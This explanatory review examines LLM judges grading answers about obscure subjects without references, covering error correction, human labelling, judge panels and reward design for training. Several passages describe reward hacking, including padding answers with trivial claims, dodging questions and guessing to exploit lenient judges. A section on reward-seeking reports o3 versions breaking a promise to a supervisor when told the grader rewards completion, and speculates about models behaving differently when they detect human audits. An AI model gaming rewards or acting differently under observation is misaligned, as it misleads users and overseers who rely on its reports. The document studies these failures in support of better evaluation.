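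In the two-number model, how much search helps depends heavily on the supply of sources. Without search, the earlier judge with k = 0.2 and g = 0.8 accepts 64% of wrong answers. If search settles 90% of the answers the judge couldn't otherwise check, that share falls to about 6%. If search settles 25% of them, the share falls only to 48%.

The developer could tell the judge to be suspicious whenever a search fails. If that lowered g from 0.8 to 0.2, the judge would accept only 12% of wrong answers in the case where search settles 25%. But it would accept only 52% of correct answers, down from 88%. It would reject more true claims about people like Tollqvist, because few sources mention them.

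A third verdict, "no evidence found", lets the judge avoid this choice. In the same example, an ideal judge would give this verdict to 60% of answers, and the developer could report that share separately or pass those answers to a person. The judge would have to detect when the passages don't settle a claim, so a developer should test the judge on claims with related but inconclusive evidence as well as on claims with no evidence.

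## Can a few human labels correct a judge's scores?

A developer who can't supply a reference for every answer can have people grade a sample, measure how often the judge errs on that sample, and correct the judge's overall score. This works only if the judge makes the same kinds of error at the same rates on the sample as on the answers it scores. For little-known subjects, the correction can also take more human labels than grading the answers by hand.

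### The correction formula

Suppose a share p of the answers is correct. The judge accepts correct answers at a rate s and wrong ones at a rate f, its false acceptance rate. The overall share it accepts is

q = ps + (1 − p)f

Subtracting f from both sides gives q − f = p(s − f), so the true share is

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also produce false positives and false negatives. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

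If 30% of the answers to a set of rare questions are correct, an ignorant, generous judge with the s = 0.84 and f = 0.64 from the two-number model would mark 70% of them correct (0.252 + 0.448). The table shows the formula's corrections of that 70% using error rates measured on different samples.

| Sample used to measure the judge | s | f | Corrected score (true score 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common questions | 0.98 | 0.08 | 69% |
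| Nine common questions for each rare one | 0.97 | 0.24 | 63% |
| Rare questions | 0.84 | 0.64 | 30% |

Rates from common questions correct almost none of the error. A developer who picked questions at random would get the mixed sample. If 80% of the common answers are correct, rates from this sample lower the overall score from 79% to the true 75%, but they still leave the score for rare questions at more than double its true value.

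A correction can also make a score worse. In the solar-cell study by Han and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5, as the judge, scored answers that drew on a database at 66.4%, when the true figure was 52.6%. Applying the formula with the judge's rates over all six answering methods (s = 0.693 and f = 0.111) raises the score to 95%. This happens because the judge was far more lenient towards database answers than towards the rest.

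Lee and colleagues show that the formula stays valid when the share of correct answers differs between the labelled sample and the answers being scored, an advantage over several other methods. But s and f must be the same in both, and the two-number model predicts that they change as subjects become rarer.

A judge's error rates can change with the subject and with the model being graded. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large grade two models' answers to exam questions. In biology, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (s − f was 0.09), but did better with Qwen's (0.38). In maths, s − f was 0.40 for Gemma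 and 0.52 for Qwen.

Measuring separate rates for each model removed the confident wrong result but left a margin of error running from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Fiedler recommends reporting s − f for every model before trusting a corrected comparison. The biology questions weren't chosen for obscurity, so this result shows that borrowed rates can fail but doesn't show that rarity causes the failure.

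### How many labels does it take?

Even with the right rates, the corrected score is imprecise when s and f are close together. On the rare questions, s − f is 0.20, and dividing by 0.20 multiplies any sampling error in q by five. If the judge grades 1,000 answers, the margin of error on its score of 70% is about 2.8 points, which becomes about 14 points after the correction.

That assumes the developer knows s and f exactly. Measuring f as 0.60 instead of 0.64 would change the corrected score from 30% to 42%. If people label 200 rare answers chosen at random and the developer uses those labels to estimate both rates, the margin grows to about 34 points. Averaging the same 200 labels without the judge would estimate the true score to within about 6 points.

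Correcting a judge's scores can be worthwhile if the judge is accurate enough. When a judge is equally good at grading right and wrong answers, the analysis by Lee and colleagues implies that it must grade at least 85% of each correctly before the correction can be more precise than using the human labels alone. They tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, and the correction was not more precise for any of them. It was more precise for GPT-4.1 mini on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

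Other methods use the labels more efficiently. Prediction-powered inference starts from the judge's average score over all the answers and subtracts its average error on the labelled ones. A refined version gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are poor predictors of the human ones, so with enough data it does no worse than human labels alone. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that no unbiased method using only right-or-wrong verdicts can do better than this refined version.

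They also calculate that using the judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most a factor of 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. When the judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the graded model is right, ρ² cannot exceed 0.5. A developer then still needs at least half as many human labels as without the judge, however many answers the judge grades.

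For example, suppose a model is right 90% of the time and the judge agrees with people on 90% of its answers. Even if the judge catches every wrong answer, the 10% it misjudges must all be correct answers that it rejected. Half of its rejections are then mistaken, ρ² is 0.44, and 100 human labels combined with the judge's scores give an estimate about as precise as 180 human labels alone.

The factor of two doesn't apply to the rare questions, because the judge agrees with people on 50% of the answers and the model is right on only 30%. The general limit is much tighter there, though:

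| Questions | True score | s − f | ρ² | Most that 100 human labels can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 80% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 526 labels |
| Rare | 30% | 0.20 | 0.04 | 104 labels |

On common questions, the judge could save four-fifths of the labelling. On rare ones it saves about 4%.

In experiments by Dorner and colleagues, the possible gain was usually below two and often much smaller. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, it exceeded two when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The researchers note that larger gains are possible when judging is much easier than answering. This is the case when the judge has a correct reference, but usually not when it grades obscure facts without one.

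### Bounding the judge's error rates

With few labels, estimates of s and f can be far off by chance. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by restricting each error rate to a plausible range. Within those ranges, the method looks for the combination of p, s and f that best fits both the human-labelled answers and the much larger set that only the judge has graded.

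The labelled answers set these ranges. If people identify 20 wrong answers and the judge accepted 13 of them, the method's default 75% interval keeps f between about 0.52 and 0.75. The range narrows as people label more answers.

A second version divides the answers into regions and estimates the rates separately in each. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, the basic method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the best alternatives, and the regional version by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. They are useful but modest, since a 30% drop in squared error would shrink a 6-point margin of error only to about 5 points.

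Shen and colleagues formed the regions by the judge's confidence, not by the rarity of the subject. A developer could form them by Wikipedia pageviews instead, so that the rates for rare subjects wouldn't be based mostly on answers about common ones. But each region would need its own labels, and a small random sample would contain too few answers about rare subjects to measure either rate well.

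The ranges also have to be right. The researchers prove that fixing the error rates at wrong values creates a bias that no amount of data removes. On the rare questions, a small mistake in f distorts the result more than twice as much as an equal mistake in s, because 70% of the answers are wrong. Ranges taken from common questions would therefore be especially harmful if they kept f too low.

### Would more judges help?

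Developers sometimes combine several judges by majority vote, hoping that their errors cancel out. For the rare questions, this would fail even if the judges erred independently, because they accept most wrong answers and voting amplifies the more common verdict. Three independent judges that each accept 64% of wrong answers would accept 70% of them by majority vote.

Real judges also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared three LLM judges with Jev, a model that gives a probability for each permitted grade and writes no text. They used human-graded material that included essays, dialogues and chatbot replies, and took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets, 84 in all. The LLM judges gave the same wrong grade as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%), compared with about 50.3% if their errors had been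 independent. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated Jev's wrong grade 94.8% of the time.

Some of these shared errors may be matters of opinion. Of the 72 errors on material with several human raters, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. Most of the judges also graded lower than people did, so the study is not evidence that judges share a tendency to be generous. Even so, combining verdicts never significantly improved on the most accurate single judge.

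Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures how much judges' errors overlap. Nine models from seven families decided how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from it or contradicts it, on 1,000 items. 100 people had labelled each item. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, k judges are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent ones. With φ = 0.391, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and no number of similar judges could be equivalent to more than about 2.6.

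All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

Neither study tested obscure facts. Models train on much of the same text, so several judges probably lack the same information about Anders Tollqvist, but nobody appears to have measured whether judges' errors overlap more on lesser-known subjects.

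Rejecting an answer when even a few judges object can work better than a majority vote. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a summary from a research centre at the National University of Singapore, reports that this rule was much more robust in the programming-feedback study by Jain and colleagues. On rare questions, however, the rule also rejects more correct answers. If one objection from three independent judges is enough to reject an answer, the panel accepts 26% of wrong answers, compared with 64% for a single judge, but it accepts only 59% of correct answers, compared with 84%.

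Modelling each judge's error rates worked even better in that study. With five human-labelled datasets, the largest error in the estimated scores fell to 1.2%, half that of the best combination of 14 judges. But all the feedback concerned school programming exercises, so the labelled material closely resembled the rest. A developer scoring answers about thousands of unrelated obscure subjects would find it much harder to assemble a labelled sample that resembled the rest.

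### Calibrating with references

Kranti and Vajjala recommend calibrating a judge by comparing its verdicts on a sample of answers with and without references. If many verdicts change when the references are added, the judge isn't reliable enough to use without them.

The same comparison could supply s and f for the correction formula. The developer would treat the verdicts made with references as correct, then count how often the judge accepts right answers (s) and wrong answers (f) when it has no references. This needs fewer human verdicts than labelling every answer, but someone still has to find the references.

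The verdicts with references can also be wrong, as Qwen3-8B's sometimes were in the solar-cell study, so people should check part of the sample. The sample should include enough rare questions to measure them separately.

### A correct average with wrong verdicts

Suppose the developer does all this and recovers the true score of 30%. Out of 1,000 answers to rare questions, the judge accepted 700, of which 252 are correct and 448 are wrong. It rejected the other 300, of which 48 are correct. The formula gives the right total but doesn't show which of the 700 accepted answers are wrong.

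Knowing a judge's error rates doesn't show which of its verdicts are wrong. An accepted answer has a 36% chance of being correct and a rejected one has a 16% chance, so any single answer is probably wrong, whatever the verdict. Changing the verdicts to match would mean rejecting every answer.

Calibrating a judge's confidence within groups of similar answers has the same limit. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) proves that if the calibrated judge scores every case in a set at 0.5 or above, at least about half of them deserve the positive label, less an allowance for error that grows as the set shrinks. This guarantee applies to the set as a whole and doesn't show which cases deserve the label.

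An accurate total may be enough for a published score. But training relies on each verdict, so a developer who trained a model on the 700 accepted answers would still be teaching it 448 false ones.

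## What happens when the judge's verdicts become training labels?

The simplest way to train a model on a judge's verdicts is imitation. The model writes several answers to each question, and the developer trains it to produce more answers like the ones the judge accepted or scored highest. With the ignorant, generous judge, this filter raises the share of correct answers from 80% to 98% on common questions, but only from 30% to 36% on rare ones.

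Which answer scores highest also depends a good deal on luck. When Girrbach and colleagues had judges rate the same response ten times, even the most consistent judges gave their most frequent score only 70% to 80% of the time.

Developers can also turn verdicts into preference pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO). Suppose each pair contains a guess and an admission of ignorance, and the judge prefers the guess whenever it would accept that guess as correct. On rare questions, 70% of the labels then favour the guess, although only 30% of the guesses are right.

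A reward model trained on the judge's verdicts removes the need to call the judge for every answer, but it can repeat the judge's errors on questions the judge never graded.

In reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new answers during training, and a judge or reward model scores each one. GRPO, a common method, samples a group of answers to the same question and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average.

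### When guessing pays

Reinforcement learning can teach a model when to answer as well as what to answer. Suppose the reward is 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected answer and 0.5 for admitting ignorance. The table shows the average reward for answering under four graders. The two ignorant judges come from the two-number model, with k = 0.2 on rare questions and g = 0.8 for one and 0.2 for the other.

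| Grader | Guess on a rare question (30% right) | Answer to a common question (80% right) | Confidence at which answering a rare question pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct grading | 0.30 | 0.80 | Above 50% |
| Correct grading, 20% of verdicts flipped at random | 0.38 | 0.68 | Above 50% |
| Ignorant, generous judge | 0.70 | 0.80 | Always |
| Ignorant, strict judge | 0.22 | 0.74 | Never |

On a rare question, correct grading rewards the model more for admitting ignorance than for guessing, while the generous judge rewards guessing more. Both graders give a reward of 0.80 for answering common questions, so a developer who looked only at those would see no difference.

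The generous judge accepts 64% of wrong answers on rare questions, so even a model that was certain its answer about Anders Tollqvist was false would score higher by giving it than by admitting ignorance. To favor guessing only when the model is more than 50% confident, the developer would have to raise the credit for admitting ignorance to 0.74. On common questions, that credit would discourage the model from answering unless it was at least 73% sure.

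In practice an admission may earn much less than 0.5, since judges in the EMBER tests marked down even correct answers that expressed doubt.

A strict judge with equally limited knowledge causes the opposite problem. It gives a correct answer to a rare question an average reward of only 0.36, so the model gets the most reward by declining every such question, including those it could answer.

### Why random errors matter less

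Random errors make individual rewards less reliable but average out over thousands of answers. With 20% of verdicts flipped at random, the model still earns more by declining the rare question and answering the common one. More training doesn't correct for the generous judge's errors, because it only gives the model more evidence that guessing earns 0.70.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic rewards, calls an error random if it depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if some feature of the response causes it, such as a certain word or layout. Training can teach a model to produce the features that cause systematic errors, but random errors have no such features for the model to learn.

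The review also shows that purely random errors multiply GRPO's learning signal by one minus the sum of the two error rates. This equals s − f in the correction formula, which is 0.20 on the rare questions. If the model always had to answer, training would still push it towards correct answers, but only a fifth as strongly. The false acceptance rate would have no further effect, because it raises the expected reward of every answer in the group equally. But when the model can admit ignorance for a fixed credit, false acceptances raise the expected reward only for answering, which makes guessing more attractive than admitting ignorance.

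False acceptances may also do more lasting harm than false rejections. According to *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a model can learn to avoid the outputs that trigger systematic false rejections and still improve at its task, but systematic false acceptances can stall its progress. If what triggers them is easy to learn and conflicts with doing the task well, performance can collapse to about random guessing.

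This difference may not hold for obscure facts. If a judge rejects true statements about Tollqvist because it can't confirm them, rewording them may not help, and the model may learn to leave them out.

### Reward models on unfamiliar questions

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested an incentive much like the one in the worked example. They trained Llama 2 7B by reinforcement learning on general-knowledge questions, with 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. As the questions became less familiar, the model guessed more if abstaining also scored −3, but abstained more if abstaining scored 0.

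An answer key determined those rewards. If the generous judge had graded the answers instead, a wrong answer would have earned 0.2 points on average (0.64 × 2 − 0.36 × 3), compared with 0 for abstaining. Training on those rewards would have taught the model to guess rather than abstain.

The researchers then trained reward models to predict whether an answer was correct, varying only the training examples about unfamiliar subjects. When those examples were all correct answers, the reward model tended to predict that any answer on an unfamiliar subject was correct, and when they were all wrong, it tended to predict that any such answer was wrong, so the training examples set g in the two-number model.

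Kang and colleagues used this result to build what they call a conservative reward model, which avoids giving high scores to answers it can't assess. They had Llama 2 7B write biographies and plot summaries, then scored them with FActScore. Llama 2 7B makes many errors on unfamiliar subjects, so a reward model built on it is trained on mostly low scores for subjects that are unfamiliar to both models. They trained the standard reward model on GPT-3.5's answers instead, which could earn high scores for facts that Llama 2 7B hadn't learned.

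The standard reward model greatly overrated answers on unfamiliar subjects, while the conservative one did not. The table shows the share of true facts that models produced after training.

| Training | Biographies | Plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

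Kang and colleagues attribute the difference to the standard model's overestimates. But the conservative reward model had also trained on answers similar to those it later graded, which could have made it more accurate regardless of its caution.

Training with the conservative reward led to far fewer false claims without reducing the number of true ones, and this benefit appeared at every level of familiarity. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an old television puppet show, the model trained only by imitation described a small yellow dog and its owner. The model trained with the conservative reward called it a series of short films featuring puppets, which is vaguer but much closer to the truth.

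The measure of familiarity was the number of errors the untrained model made on a subject, not the subject's popularity. The two are probably related, but the results don't show how the outcome changes for people with fewer pageviews.

### Training with an LLM judge

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) had a version of Llama 2 70B grade its own answers for how well they followed instructions, then trained it on the resulting preference pairs. The retrained model beat the earlier version in 72.9% of comparisons on a test of helpfulness. But the average number of false facts in its biographies rose from 26.8 to 35.0, while the average number of true ones rose only from 21.1 to 24.6.

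The biographies also grew about 22% longer, so a preference for detail explains part of the increase. Adding preference pairs from a grader that checked facts against retrieved text reduced false facts to 30.3. Also changing the earlier imitation stage reduced false facts to 28.5 and raised true facts to 25.9.

Better labels don't always make a model more accurate, though. In a pilot study with Llama 2 7B, researchers paired biographies written with retrieved documents with ones the model wrote from memory, and always labeled those written with documents as the preferred answers. In the preferred biographies, 55.4% of the facts were correct, compared with 39.1% in those written from memory. After training on the pairs, the model got only 23.5% of its facts right. The researchers suggest that it learned to produce kinds of details it didn't know. Training a model on a true biography of Tollqvist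 as the preferred answer could do the same harm, even if the judge was right to prefer it.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) compared rewards for training Qwen3-8B on factual requests from real chatbot conversations. One reward was an LLM judge's score for overall quality, from 0 to 10. Another, VeriScore, was the share of an answer's claims that retrieved documents supported. A third, which the researchers designed, gave 1 point if an answer contradicted nothing in the documents and 0 otherwise.

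| Training | False claims, biographies | False claims, all long answers | Wrong answers, short questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 61.9% | 60.6% |
| LLM judge's quality score | 80.4% | 65.4% | 58.4% |
| VeriScore | 51.7% | 40.6% | 42.3% |
| No contradiction with documents | 45.8% | 37.5% | 27.6% |

Training on the judge's score made long answers less accurate, and the smaller Qwen3-4B showed the same pattern. This is the closest direct test of how an LLM judge's generosity affects training, but the judge was grading quality, not accuracy. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the answer's score by only 0.1. The loss of accuracy may therefore have come from the judge rewarding detail rather than failing to recognise false claims.

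Wrong answers to short questions became slightly less common after training on the judge's score, which the incentive example wouldn't predict. One of the two sets of short questions, PopQA, covers entities of varying popularity, but the researchers report only its overall results.

None of these experiments breaks down its results by the rarity of the subject. Lin and colleagues could do so fairly easily, because their test used the 183 people in *FActScore*, who already fall into five frequency bands. Their only comparison of this kind is a pair of examples. After training on its own preferences, the model made many false claims in a detailed biography of the little-known actress Marianne McAndrew, but got most details right for the better-known Ji Sung. With the fact-checked training added, the model wrote a shorter biography of McAndrew with fewer errors.

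Training with a judge that has no reference can work well when the judge is accurate. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on maths problems using a judge built by their own company. The judge's score was an estimated probability that the answer was correct, and they had calibrated it on 1,024 labelled answers. The model's accuracy on a standard maths test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% when it was trained with an answer key. Random rewards raised accuracy by less than one percentage point.

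The judge's calibration was worse on 1,758 problems that the untrained model mostly failed. It gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. Training on those problems alone with the judge's scores still raised test accuracy to 74.1%. Training with the answer key instead gave 75.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. These problems were difficult rather than obscure, and the model got no credit for admitting ignorance.

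A judge's scores can also become less reliable during training. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that models trained with ordinary LLM judges kept earning higher scores from those judges, but their scores from a separate, gold-standard judge eventually fell.

### Feedback without changing the model

A judge's feedback can also make answers worse without any retraining, when a model uses it to revise them. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* tested this on 1,080 responses with 1,664 requirements that a program could check, such as a word limit. The judge saw each response but not the task or its requirements, and a model then revised the response using the judge's feedback.

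When the model revised its responses using feedback from a judge that couldn't see the instructions, the share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%. Asking the model to revise without feedback raised the share to 87%, and feedback from a judge that could see the instructions raised it to 88%. The model fixed about as many failures with the uninformed judge's feedback (90) as without any feedback (98), but it broke 331 requirements it had already met, compared with 56 without feedback. In a three-round test on 300 of the responses, the share fell each round, from 85.1% at the start to 68.3% at the end.

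This resembles training on a judge's verdicts, but here the judge erred by complaining about requirements the model had already met. Of the 331 requirements that the model then broke, the judge had wrongly complained about 185, and the rest broke as side effects of unrelated changes. A generous judge would probably have left more of the responses alone. The experiment shows that a model can lose accuracy by following uninformed feedback, but it isn't evidence about false acceptances.

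A test on factual questions is closer to reference-free grading, because the judge saw the question and answer but not the source. Revising with the judge's feedback lowered the share of correct answers from 77% to 73%. Revising without feedback lowered it to 74%, so the feedback may have added little harm.

### Passing labels to smaller graders

Researchers also use a large judge's scores to train smaller graders, which could pass the judge's errors on to many other models. Alam, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) built a family of small scoring models called OmniScore this way in *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge*. GPT-4.1 labelled about 564,000 items in 107 languages, rating each item's informativeness, clarity, plausibility and faithfulness from 1 to 5.

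People graded the 8,617 test items, which cover only Arabic, Assamese, Bengali, English, Hindi and Nepali. The best OmniScore model differed from the human scores by an average of 0.80 points in Assamese and 0.73 in Nepali, about the same as the 0.78 in English. This is encouraging because Assamese and Nepali have much less text than English. The other 101 languages, including the rarest, have no human-graded test items.

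Alam and colleagues warn that the small models probably inherit GPT-4.1's systematic errors and may work less well in low-resource languages. Those errors could include grading too harshly. GPT-4.1 gave news summaries in the training data an average of 1.62 for informativeness, while people gave test summaries from the same collection 4.24. The items differ, and the training set covers more languages, but such a large gap suggests that GPT-4.1 was much stricter. The best OmniScore model also had its largest average error, 1.09 points, on summaries.

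OmniScore is designed to evaluate text. If a developer used its scores as rewards to train a model in Yoruba, for example, the model could learn GPT-4.1's preferences without any Yoruba speaker having checked them.

### Learning what the grader rewards

A model might learn to exploit a judge's ignorance deliberately. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and the other copy's said the reverse.

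Each copy then received a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the effect of the grader's supposed preference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also followed the grader's style preferences more, although the size of the trend varied.

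A model with this tendency might invent a career for Tollqvist if it expected a judge without references, but admit ignorance if it expected a careful human check. Human audits would then miss the problem if the model could recognise them. This possibility is untested, because Højmark and colleagues didn't include factual questions.

### Rewards backed by retrieval

Checking answers against documents is the best-tested way to reduce false claims during training. After training with the reward that penalised contradictions, Qwen3-8B made 13.6 claims per biography, down from 30.0, but correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, the trained model declined to answer 55.2% of the questions, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

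This reward has a gap for poorly documented subjects. Chen, Asai and colleagues removed training questions for which a search returned fewer than three documents, which would probably have excluded Tollqvist. If the documents didn't mention his career, an invented one would contradict nothing and earn full credit. An admission of ignorance would earn the same, so the reward wouldn't favor either answer. The model would have to carry over the habit of admitting ignorance from better-documented subjects, and Kang and colleagues' results suggest that it might.

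VeriScore has the opposite weakness. It gives credit only for claims that documents support, so it can discourage true statements about subjects with few sources.

A factuality reward can also lead a model to avoid the question. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, describe an early training run in which a user asked who Leon Wildes was. The model replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. To prevent this, they used a reward with three parts:

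R = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB

F is the number of supported claims, T is the total number of claims, and B is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The constants λ and μ weight detail and overall quality. This reward lowered the rate of false claims by an average of 23.1 percentage points across six test sets, while the number of correct facts rose by 23%.

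However, the formula gives little credit for admitting ignorance. An admission contains no factual claims, so its first two terms are zero, while an answer with one supported claim and nine unsupported ones earns more from both. The admission can score higher overall only if the judge prefers it strongly enough to outweigh that difference.

Specialist fields can have a similar problem. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, warns that if a penalty is based on the share of false claims, a model can lower it by padding its answers. If two of an answer's ten claims are false, adding ten true but trivial ones halves the false share without correcting either error.

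*Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that weaker judges may accept very long wrong answers even when their prompt contains the correct reference answer, and so misdirect the model's training.

### Credit for admitting ignorance

Giving no credit for abstaining encourages guessing even when the grading is perfect. *KARL* (2026) found that rewarding only correct answers eliminated abstention and led to many false answers. But a fixed credit can make a model abstain too much. On hard questions, a group of sampled answers often contains only wrong answers and abstentions. GRPO compares rewards within the group, so any credit larger than the reward for a wrong answer makes abstaining more likely. Once a group contains only abstentions, its rewards are equal and learning stops.

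*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

With the generous judge, the same kind of group would often push the model towards answering rather than abstaining, because the judge would score 64% of the wrong answers as 1 and the abstentions as only 0.5. Giving credit for admitting ignorance therefore works only if the grader can recognise a wrong answer.

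### Auditing rare answers during training

People could check some of the rare answers and replace the judge's verdicts with their own. If that were the only change, they would have to check more than half of those answers to bring the average score for a guess below 0.5. A large penalty for false claims would greatly reduce the checking needed. If a false answer lost 5 points when checked, checking slightly more than 5% of rare answers would be enough. Answering common questions would still earn about 0.75 if people checked those answers at the same rate.

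A run like the one by Agnihotri and Kapoor produces 25,600 answers. If all of them concerned rare subjects, people would have to check about 1,330, which would take roughly 220 hours at ten minutes each. They would also need a way to record "no evidence found" without applying the 5-point penalty. Otherwise the model would lose points for some true claims about people like Tollqvist.

Developers could instead use human labels to correct the rewards. If human audits show that the judge accepts 84% of correct rare answers and 64% of wrong ones, developers can give 1.8 points for each accepted answer and −3.2 for each rejected one. Correct answers then earn 1 on average and wrong answers earn 0, as they would with perfect grading. Individual rewards are still often wrong, but reinforcement learning can average over many of them, unlike training a model to imitate the accepted answers.

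This correction works only while the judge's error rates stay the same, and training rewards the model for answers that change them. If the model learned to add invented citations that raised the judge's false acceptance rate to 80%, a wrong answer would score 0.8 on average and guessing would be rewarded again. The audits would therefore have to continue throughout training, using new samples of rare answers from the current model.
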